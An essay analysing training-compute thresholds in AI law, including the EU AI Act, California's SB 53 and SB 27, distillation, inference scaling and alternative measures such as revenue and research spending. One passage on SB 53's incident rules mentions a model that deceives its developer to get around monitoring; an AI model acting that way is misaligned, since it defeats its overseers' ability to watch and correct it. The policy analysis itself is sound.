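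200,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP

or less than one percent of the systemic-risk threshold. If the Act did contribute, it was through its general duties or its rules on labelling AI-generated images. A fairly small company gave up an open model that was nowhere near the line for the most powerful systems.

Companies also have reasons unrelated to the law to keep weights private, such as charging for access, hiding their methods from competitors and preventing misuse. Mark Zuckerberg, who had been the best-known advocate of open weights among the heads of large technology companies, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly as its systems approached superintelligence. If Meta publishes fewer weights in future, it will be hard to tell how much any law contributed. A decision that affects only one region, or only models just above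 a threshold, would be much better evidence of a law's effect than a general move towards closed models.

### What would happen without a threshold

Defenders of thresholds argue that the alternatives would be worse for small developers, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. A 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit on how governments could verify compliance with rules on large training runs already incorporated this idea. Shavit's scheme monitors large collections of specialised chips but not ordinary consumer devices, so most people who train models would never notice it. The essay in Transformer makes the political argument that costly tests for every new model would entrench the biggest companies.

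The indirect effects strengthen this argument if the alternative really is duties for everyone. The university laboratory would have to test its own fine-tuned model. It would also have fewer models to start from, because developers of small open models would face the same costs as developers of large ones, with much less money. Many owners of small models on Hugging Face would probably delete them rather than pay for a test.

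A legislature that wants to spare small companies can exempt them directly. SB 53 already does this for its heavier duties with a revenue test, which doesn't require counting operations. A compute threshold adds an exemption for the small models of large companies. If a company with $50 billion in revenue trains a modest model for sorting photographs, a revenue test alone would bring that model under the law, but a compute threshold leaves it out. That is sensible, since the model is unlikely to be dangerous, but it does little for start-ups. Transformer's essay rejects measures such as the number of users or the money spent because they track a model's abilities less well than compute does. That is a fair objection to using them to find dangerous models, but it applies much less to deciding who can afford a test.

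The essay also assumes "a compute threshold that slowly rises over time". The EU's threshold has not risen, so it will protect fewer start-ups as chips get cheaper.

For people who only use other developers' models, the position of the threshold matters less than the duties it places on developers above it. A developer that only has to publish a report has little reason to withhold its weights, because the report takes about the same effort whether the weights are open or closed. But a developer that is responsible for whatever others do with the weights has a strong reason to withhold them, even if the threshold is so high that only three companies are above it. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore not help a laboratory whose preferred model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, while lighter conditions on release might.

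## Practices that the compute count misses

A developer can make an AI system more capable, or use it in riskier ways, without adding much to its training compute. For example, the developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, let a finished model work on a problem for longer, build a specialised model that needs little computation, or use a model inside the company long before release. How much of this a threshold misses depends partly on what the law requires developers to count.

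### What goes into the total

Under a recital of the EU AI Act, training compute includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. Under the European Commission's broader guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data that is not public, this includes the compute used to generate output that the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

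Providers may leave out the compute they use to test a model, to train the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, to train a parent model used in distillation, and to do research that informed the researchers but did not train the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the research exclusion means that even an exact total omits most of a company's compute.

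SB 53 is much less detailed. The text on Counsel Stack counts a developer's later training as well as the original run, but does not mention synthetic data. A lawyer could argue either that the compute used to generate synthetic data counts as part of the training run, or that it doesn't, because the legislature would have mentioned it if it had meant to include it.

An invented model shows how much this can matter. It has 100 billion parameters and its developer pretrains it on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 10^24. Some of the pretraining text came from a larger model with 400 billion parameters, which wrote 2 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept a quarter. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the synthetic text cost

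2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model's own training had taken 3.6 × 10^25.

| What the rule counts | Total | Side of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler advised | 8.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| Pretraining and later training, a narrow reading of SB 53's wording | 9.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus the synthetic text the developer kept | 9.8 × 10^24 | Below |
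| The same, plus the synthetic text it threw away, as in the EU guidelines | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| The same, plus the larger model's training | 4.7 × 10^25 | Above |

If the model used ten times as much compute at every stage, the same problem would arise at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The total would be 9.4 × 10^25 under a narrow reading of SB 53 and 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's method.

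Later training can also use far more compute than in this example. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining Grok 4. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half of the total.

Regulators mostly rely on developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, American or British approaches. The EU guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

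### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce a strong teacher model's answers to a large number of questions. These answers usually include written-out reasoning, which makes each example more useful than a question and final answer alone.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training on questions and answers alone with training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the model solved 0.76 percent before any training, 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52 and 55 percent after training on the reasoning. On the harder MATH test, its score rose from 1 to 11 percent with questions and answers alone, and only to between 12 and 16 percent with the reasoning. The jump on GSM8K probably exaggerates what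 Llama learned from the other models. Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model scores above 70 percent, so the ability was already easy to bring out.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a better guide to what distillation does to a compute count. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI gives the results. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1 percent against 71.5. The distillation used about 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them took

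6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Alibaba had trained the original on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each pass of distillation therefore added about 0.02 percent to the total and cost less than $1,000 at the price implied by SB 1047. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 622 hours of chip time, compared with an estimated 1.2 million hours to train one in the ordinary way.

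Comparisons like these overstate the savings from distillation because they leave out the compute already used to train the teacher, and usually the compute for the student's basic training too. Smaller students are also less capable. The R1 student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent on AIME. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold the technique and that Chinese companies would not suffer massively without it. In April 2026 the White House also said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the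 cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

Even a severalfold saving in compute can bring a model below a fixed threshold. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to a quarter, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs only 7.5 × 10^24, and the EU's presumption no longer applies to it.

New York's legislature tried to deal with this by including models distilled from a frontier model in its original RAISE Act. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law applied only to developers whose total compute spending exceeded $100 million, with at least one frontier model costing over $5 million. At a dollar per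 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the law's main compute threshold. The distillation clause would therefore have covered much smaller models, though not one that cost $1,000 to distil. The amended law dropped the clause, and SB 53 never had one.

The EU's position depends on who does the distilling. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its model after the main pretraining run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the original model's compute also counts for smaller variants. But the annex lets a provider leave out the training of a parent model, even when the parent and the student count as the same model. The two passages are hard to reconcile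 for a company that distils its own model into a student with a separate pretraining run. The rule is clearer for an outsider that distils somebody else's model, which counts the compute for its own training and for generating any non-public data, but not for the teacher's training.

### Computation after training

A developer or user can also give a finished model more inference compute. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, make several attempts and keep the best, or work as an agent that uses tools and responds to the results. Several agents can divide a job among themselves. None of this changes the model's parameters or its training compute.

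Ord, citing a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, estimates that using ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as using three to ten times the pretraining compute. With ten times the inference compute, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

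More recent tests come from Britain's AI Security Institute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, they raised the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The models could also submit answers up to 999 times. Performance rose substantially on the exam, advanced mathematics, tasks in a computer terminal and cybersecurity, but less in medicine and on one test of software engineering. Newer models generally achieved more with the large budgets than older ones.

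In some of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, which helped determine whether they should continue. A doctor or lawyer who asks a model for advice usually can't provide this feedback, but an attacker often can, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a sensible hierarchy, found no such gains. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort increased its token use by 12 percent and changed its mean score by −1.0 points (confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). Combining three runs changed the score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method, and tripled the cost. Picking the best of the three using the reference answers added 4.5 points, so some runs were better, but the system had no reliable way to tell which. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)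 likewise reports that small models can beat larger ones on hard reasoning tasks when inference compute is allocated well, but that this depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

The amounts of compute are tiny by the standards of training. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and an agent processes 10 million tokens, the job takes about

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

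A thousand such agents would use 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. How much they would achieve together is less certain. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which the model has to keep working in one environment. Those attempts were independent, however, and agents that share results could do better or worse.

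In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) claims that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. That seems optimistic as a general claim, because even if Ord's ratio held throughout, closing this hundredfold gap would take between 100 and about 16,000 times as much inference compute, and the gains may level off first.

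Ansari is right about the law, though. The EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory approach base no duties on the amount of inference, and California's definition counts only training compute. The EU guidelines come closest in their procedure for contesting the systemic-risk presumption, where the Commission advises providers to describe the model's expected tool use and context length (the amount of text it can handle at once).

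*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Adding all inference to the training total would be a mistake, because the total would then depend on how heavily the model is used. A model with 50 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day uses 10^23 FLOP a day and would pass 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, while a more dangerous model with few users could stay below. Inference per task is a better indication of ability, but it varies between users and the developer cannot know it before training.

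The EU's count does include some inference. According to Ord, reports suggest that OpenAI ran o1 many times to produce training data for o3. The Commission's rule on synthetic data would count that inference, but SB 53's wording leaves it unclear whether that law would. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international limit on AI training, raises concerns about the same practice. A model that reasons at length can produce good data for its successor, which can then produce better data, and so on.

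Reliance on inference also limits how much people can do with a model. If each task needs 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Ord therefore expects heavy inference to reduce the initial impact of very capable systems. This is somewhat reassuring about sudden effects on the whole economy, but less so about a single attack, since an attacker may be willing to use that much computation on one task.

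### Narrow models

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a biological model called Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 and its lower line of 10^23 operations for such models. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, so its training took about

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

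This is 22 times the order's biological line but less than a quarter of the EU's line for systemic-risk models.

In September 2025, researchers at the institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people. Evo 2's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data, which probably affected the model's risk far more than any plausible change in its compute would have.

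Lowering the threshold would not bring biological models under the current laws, because those laws also require a model to be general. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can only play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that only works with DNA would normally be excluded too, although the guidelines allow exceptions. SB 53 applies to a "foundation model", which must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses, so a biological model trained with 10^27 operations could still fall outside it.

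How serious this gap is depends on who can use the models. Turning a design into a virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill, which a specialised biological model does not supply. A general-purpose model that can run biological software and explain the results to a beginner may matter more, and it could exceed the compute threshold. Its developer would then have good reason to test it together with the specialised tools.

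### Use inside the company

Companies can use a new model internally for months to write code, run experiments or produce training data. The compute count still captures such a model, because its total crosses the threshold during training. But many legal duties begin only when the company offers the model to others, so the count may have little effect until then. Outsiders who compare compute with capability also see only released models, and Ord warns that policymakers may have less insight into the most advanced models if companies use more inference in training.

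In the EU, most duties apply to a company that places a model on the market. The guidelines extend this to internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. On that reading, the duties would cover a bank that lets an unreleased model decide on loans, but might not cover an AI company that uses one only to design its next model. Ansari, citing legal research by Pistillo, treats it as established that the Act applies to internal use with narrow exceptions. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question and gives arguments for both answers.

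SB 53 is clearer, defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The transparency report is due before then, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's own development, storage and use of a model, and large frontier developers' framework and risk-assessment duties extend to internal use. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million is not "large" under the law, so it has neither duty, however it uses its model.

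The state also learns about only some of what goes wrong. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Outside experts can examine a model before general release if the company agrees. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A single assessment of an unreleased model can therefore go out of date as development continues, so a law that covers internal use would need repeated tests or at least regular reports.

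### Never covered, displaced or grown anyway

Critics sometimes conflate three claims when they imply that thresholds drove developers towards all these practices. A law may never have covered a practice, as SB 53 never covered models that work only with DNA. A law may push developers towards a practice by making it cheaper than the alternative. Or the practice may grow for commercial reasons and would have grown without the law.

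The compute count misses practices for different reasons, which call for different remedies. If the definition leaves out biological models, a legislature can rewrite it. If a lump-sum compliance cost pushes developers towards heavier inference, the rule is distorting their choices, and spreading the duties over a wider range of compute would help. If inference grows because customers want better answers, the threshold becomes less useful but did not cause the growth.

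Suppose a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It could match that performance with a smaller model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using more computation to answer each user's request. At the invented price used earlier, $50 million per 10^25 FLOP, the smaller model saves $25 million in training. Without a law, the developer chooses the smaller model if the extra inference costs less than $25 million. If a law adds $5 million in compliance costs to the larger model, the developer chooses the smaller one if the extra inference costs less than $30 million.

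| Extra cost of inference | Choice without the law | Choice with the law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Smaller model | Smaller model | Grown anyway |
| $28 million | Larger model | Smaller model | Displaced |
| $60 million | Larger model | Larger model | None |

Only developers whose extra cost is between $25 million and $30 million change their behaviour because of the law. A compliance cost of this size could cause displacement, but it can't explain an industry-wide shift towards inference.

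To measure displacement, a researcher would compare developers near the threshold with developers far from it, before and after the duties began. If inference rose from 30 to 50 percent of the compute budget among developers near the threshold, and from 30 to 45 percent among the others, about 15 points would be ordinary growth and the remaining 5 would be a sign of displacement. This comparison would require companies to disclose how they divide their compute, which they rarely do. To detect a shift toward internal use, the researcher could track the time between the end of training and release, which would be especially informative if it lengthened only for models with duties at release.

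The evidence is indirect, and most of it points to commercial growth as the cause. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. Ord suggests that high-quality training data was running out, which would have made larger pretraining runs less attractive regardless of the law. The timing does not entirely rule out an effect from the AI Act, since companies already knew what it would require.

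Distillation also has commercial uses. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as a common part of the later training of that year's frontier models. Companies with models far above the threshold also use it, although adding a small model does not free them from their existing duties. Customers can save a lot of money with little loss in quality. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI, though the smaller model did considerably worse on some benchmarks.

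American export controls may have changed developers' practices more than the thresholds have. They restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, which gives those companies a strong reason to save compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If Chinese developers distil more than others, scarce chips are a more likely reason than an EU threshold that many of their models did not reach.

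### The large model behind the small one

Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that a model below the threshold can match frontier capability with extended inference and so avoid closer scrutiny. Defenders of thresholds can reply that distillation needs a strong teacher model, and extended inference needs a model that is already good enough to make progress. If that model is above the threshold, its developer has duties, and the law has some influence over everything that depends on it.

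The reply works well for a company that offers a large model and its distilled versions through its own service. The company has to assess the large model, can monitor how people use all the versions, and can close an account that seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model.

A compute threshold misses both models in a distillation when the teacher is also below it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so both R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it were below the EU's threshold. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so they could serve as teachers without meeting California's definition of a frontier model. Such cases will become more common as better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a good teacher.

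The reply is also weak when somebody else owns the student, because the teacher's developer can write an excellent safety report and still have no control over what the student does. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* points out that distilled models may not keep the original's safeguards. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude, 25 times as many as the R1 distillation used. Obtaining those tokens would not have made MiniMax subject to Anthropic's duties as a frontier developer.

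Open weights create a similar difficulty for inference, because only the user can see how long a downloaded model works on a problem. Ord notes that someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons, can use a lot of inference compute on each one. This makes more models capable enough for those tasks, including some whose training compute is below any threshold now in force.

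Tests may miss some of what even a covered model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed token budgets can understate the abilities of newer models. If an evaluator stops at 64,000 tokens and a determined user continues to 5 million, the developer may have met its duty to test the model without finding the ability that mattered.

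## Other places to draw the line, and how to move it

Better training methods, distillation and heavy inference make training compute a less reliable guide to risk, so lawmakers have good reason to consider other measures. They could base the threshold on the cost of a training run, a company's revenue or research budget, a model's test results, or its number of users. They could also set no threshold and let officials designate models individually.

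After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts studied this choice at his request. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold. In their draft, the group proposed considering how early a developer can tell which side of a threshold it is on, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggested also considering how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how well it keeps up with the technology. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, but wrote in their own names.

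The experts' examples show that training compute can be a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. Their report names eight frontier models of March 2025, at least three of which were below the 10^26-operation line that California adopted three months after the report came out. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was built on a Qwen2.5 model that took about 3.5 × 10^24, and Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model.

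### The rivals to compute

Training cost is the measure closest to compute, since it is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price of each. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold fixed in dollars therefore covers only larger and larger runs, which suits a legislature that wants to cover only the biggest spenders. But better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model drops below a dollar threshold sooner than below a compute threshold.

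Cost is also easier to dispute. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this left out earlier research and experiments. It trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. SB 1047 avoided most of this difficulty by using average cloud prices, but that made its cost test little more than a compute test expressed in dollars.

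Revenue is the easiest figure to check, because companies already keep accounts and know last year's total before they start a training run. But it is a much better guide to which companies can afford a duty than to which ought to have one, because it has little to do with danger. A supermarket chain can pass $500 million in revenue without training an AI model, while Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

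Research spending is closer to the source of new abilities than the compute used in the final training run, because it includes experiments and salaries. A company also plans its research budget in advance. However, it is hard to decide which spending counts. An engineer at a search company may work on both a language model and the ranking of advertisements, and the company has some freedom in how it divides that person's pay between them. An outsider would need to see the company's internal accounts to dispute the division.

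Measured capability tracks risk best, so Weil and colleagues recommend using it alongside compute. But a developer can't test a model before training it, although it can test partly trained versions. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, and a developer has a reason to hold back if a high score would bring expensive duties. The law would still have to specify which models must be tested.

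A threshold could also be based on the number of users, which indicates how many people a failure could reach. The EU's Digital Services Act already places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. An annex to the AI Act lists the number of users among the signs of systemic risk, and it presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users. A user threshold makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It works less well for biological weapons, where one user is enough to cause the harm, and it would not cover models that are still inside the company, because they have no outside users.

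With case-by-case designation, officials can weigh all of this evidence together, but developers can't be sure of the result in advance and may contest it for years. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress let a council of American regulators designate individual non-bank companies for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and a federal court overturned the decision in March 2016. By the end of 2018, none of the four companies the council had designated under this power was still designated. An AI model would probably be out of date before a dispute as long as MetLife's fifteen months ended.

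| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Link to catastrophic risk | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, closely | Yes, with the developer's or cloud company's records | Moderate and weakening | Developers of large models |
| Training cost | Yes, closely | Partly; accounting choices matter | Moderate and weakening faster | Developers that pay for large runs |
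| Revenue | Yes | Easily | Weak | Companies with large sales |
| Research spending | Roughly | Only with internal accounts | Moderate | Rich laboratories, even without sales |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, if testers get access | Strongest | Every developer that has to test |
| Number of users | No | For hosted models, not downloaded ones | Weak | Popular services |
| Designation | No | If officials publish their reasons | As good as the officials' information | The regulator, then the developer it picks |

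### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for a company-based line in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They proposed that the law identify the large companies that develop the most powerful models, for instance by their total spending on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies behave.

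They argue that some dangers do not belong to any one model, because a frontier laboratory trains many models, uses them internally and learns how to build better ones. A spy could steal a training method, or the company could use AI systems it has never released to do much of its research. Rules that apply to the company can address these dangers directly.

A company is also easier to identify than a model. Developers now revise their models repeatedly after pretraining, so it can be hard to say whether a revised model counts as a new one, but it is usually clear which company did the work. Because few companies spend enormous sums on AI research, a high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups, even one that trains an unusually large model.

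Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo had defended compute thresholds two months earlier, in their part of the LawAI comments. They agreed with California's draft report that compute, combined with other measures, was "at present" preferable to developer-level thresholds, because they thought the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary a great deal. They also considered compute clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk. They expected that correlation to hold as models use more inference compute because, given the same inference compute, a model with more training compute tends to do better than one with less.

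Arnold and Bernardo also argued that developers would usually know whether a rule applied to them, since models differ in compute by orders of magnitude. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26. But they also warned that efficiency gains, distillation and inference could make any fixed figure obsolete, and they did not claim that compute would remain the best measure.

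The two sides are closer than they look, because a law can use one thing to decide which companies it covers and then regulate another. SB 53 uses the compute of a single model to decide who is a frontier developer, then places most of its duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan could accept much of that and still want a different test for which companies are covered.

The main disagreement is over whether a company that spends little can build a dangerous model. If building one takes $1 billion a year of research, a spending threshold covers the right companies and doesn't need changing whenever somebody improves a training method. But if a follower can reach the same ability two years later for $10 million, a spending threshold misses that company, and a fixed compute threshold probably does too. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that followers can at least match the abilities of earlier models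 cheaply. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous those abilities were.

### Combined tests

A law that applies only to developers that meet both of two tests covers fewer developers than a law that uses either test alone. Suppose 20 developers have dangerous models, and 14 of them meet a compute test, 15 meet a spending test, and 12 meet both. A law that requires both tests misses eight of the 20. A law that requires either test covers 17 and misses three, but it also covers every harmless developer that meets either one.

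SB 53 softens this trade-off with its two tiers, because a company with a huge model and few customers still has the lighter duties. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded an amendment that added the revenue test to the existing compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a compute threshold with a research spending threshold. Its main provisions apply to a "very large frontier developer", which must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months. Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the bill on 7 December 2026, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety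 bills*.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that the bill would impose from April 2027. A covered developer could use no more than a set share of its compute for frontier research. After finishing a model, it would also have to wait a set period before using the model to automate such research, though it could sell the model to customers in the meantime. The bill does not yet specify the share or the period. Unlike the laws now in force, it would use a compute threshold to determine which developers' activity the state may cap.

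We apply the different tests to six hypothetical companies to illustrate their effects. For companies with a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, we assume that all their AI research counts as frontier research.

| Company | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research | Duties under SB 53 | Above 10^25? | Research above $1bn? | Covered by SB 27? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 3 × 10^26 | $8bn | $5bn | Heavier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
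| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $90m | $1.4bn | Lighter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25 | $2bn | $1.2bn | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^25 | $60m | $200m | None | Yes | No | No |
| Elm | 8 × 10^24 | $3bn | $2bn | None | No | Yes | No |
| Fir | 6 × 10^24 | $5m | $40m | None | No | No | No |

Birch is a rich laboratory, but SB 53 treats it leniently because it has hardly any sales. SB 27 treats it like Aspen. Opponents of a 10^25 line worry about companies like Dogwood, which SB 27's spending test exempts. Elm spends more on research than Birch or Cedar, but its training methods are so efficient that no compute line in the table reaches it. A spending test on its own would cover it. If Fir has distilled a dangerous model from someone else's, neither compute nor spending tests would cover it, and the state would need a capability test or the power to designate it.

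A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists many more criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research or AI revenue, more than 500 AI staff, and training compute above 10^26 operations. It also has a separate requirement about frontier capability. A long list makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by keeping one figure below its threshold, but each added criterion gives companies more to calculate and officials more to check.

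### Weak points in SB 27

Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they acknowledge its faults. The bill's $1 billion threshold counts only spending on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Cedar, which spends $1.2 billion on research, could move $300 million of its experiments to models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. Its counted spending would fall to $900 million, and the bill would no longer cover it, though it would be doing no less research.

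Their biggest worry is that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the cap and the waiting period. A company could do its research with a new small model while its larger ones are held back. They think methods already improve so fast that the new model would probably outperform the older, larger models still available during a delay of several months.

How likely this is depends on how much compute the older models took to train. A developer using only 9 × 10^24 operations needs methods 11 times as efficient to match a model trained with 10^26, or about 3.5 halvings of the compute required. That takes 28 months at the usual estimate of one halving every eight months, and 14 months at twice that pace. If the older model took only 2 × 10^25, the developer needs nine months at the usual pace and less than five at the faster one. The loophole is serious if the best models available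 for research are themselves quite small. Using it to match models trained with ten times the threshold compute would require much faster progress than either rate, or a small model built specially for research.

The cap on research compute is also hard to measure, because the bill sets it in operations and lets each developer choose the method of counting. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research with 16-bit numbers and the other half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers, at twice as many operations per second. Research then takes 50 percent of the company's chip time but only one-third of its operations, so the company would meet a 40 percent cap measured in operations but exceed it if measured in chip time.

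In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill as urgent but reports that roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has mixed feelings about it because of the cap on shares of compute. Lifland and colleagues also point out that a start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without a waiting period, and the results might then get back to the large developer.

### Who may change the figure

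In the EU, the Commission may change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a binding measure adopted under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council. Either of those two can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Under Article 51, the Commission must act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the line, whereas more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The Commission has had this power since August 2024, and two years later the figure was unchanged.

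South Korea's threshold is set in a decree, so the government can amend it without passing a new act. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define technical conditions and update them regularly. The order's own figures of 10^26 and 10^23 applied only until the department had defined those conditions. President Trump rescinded the order before it was clear whether this process worked.

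California has moved towards keeping the decision with the legislature. SB 1047's final draft told the state's Government Operations Agency to set new compute figures by regulation from 2027. Weil and colleagues write that the draft's thresholds could be updated only for inflation, but that is true only of its cost tests. An earlier version of SB 53 would similarly have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns.

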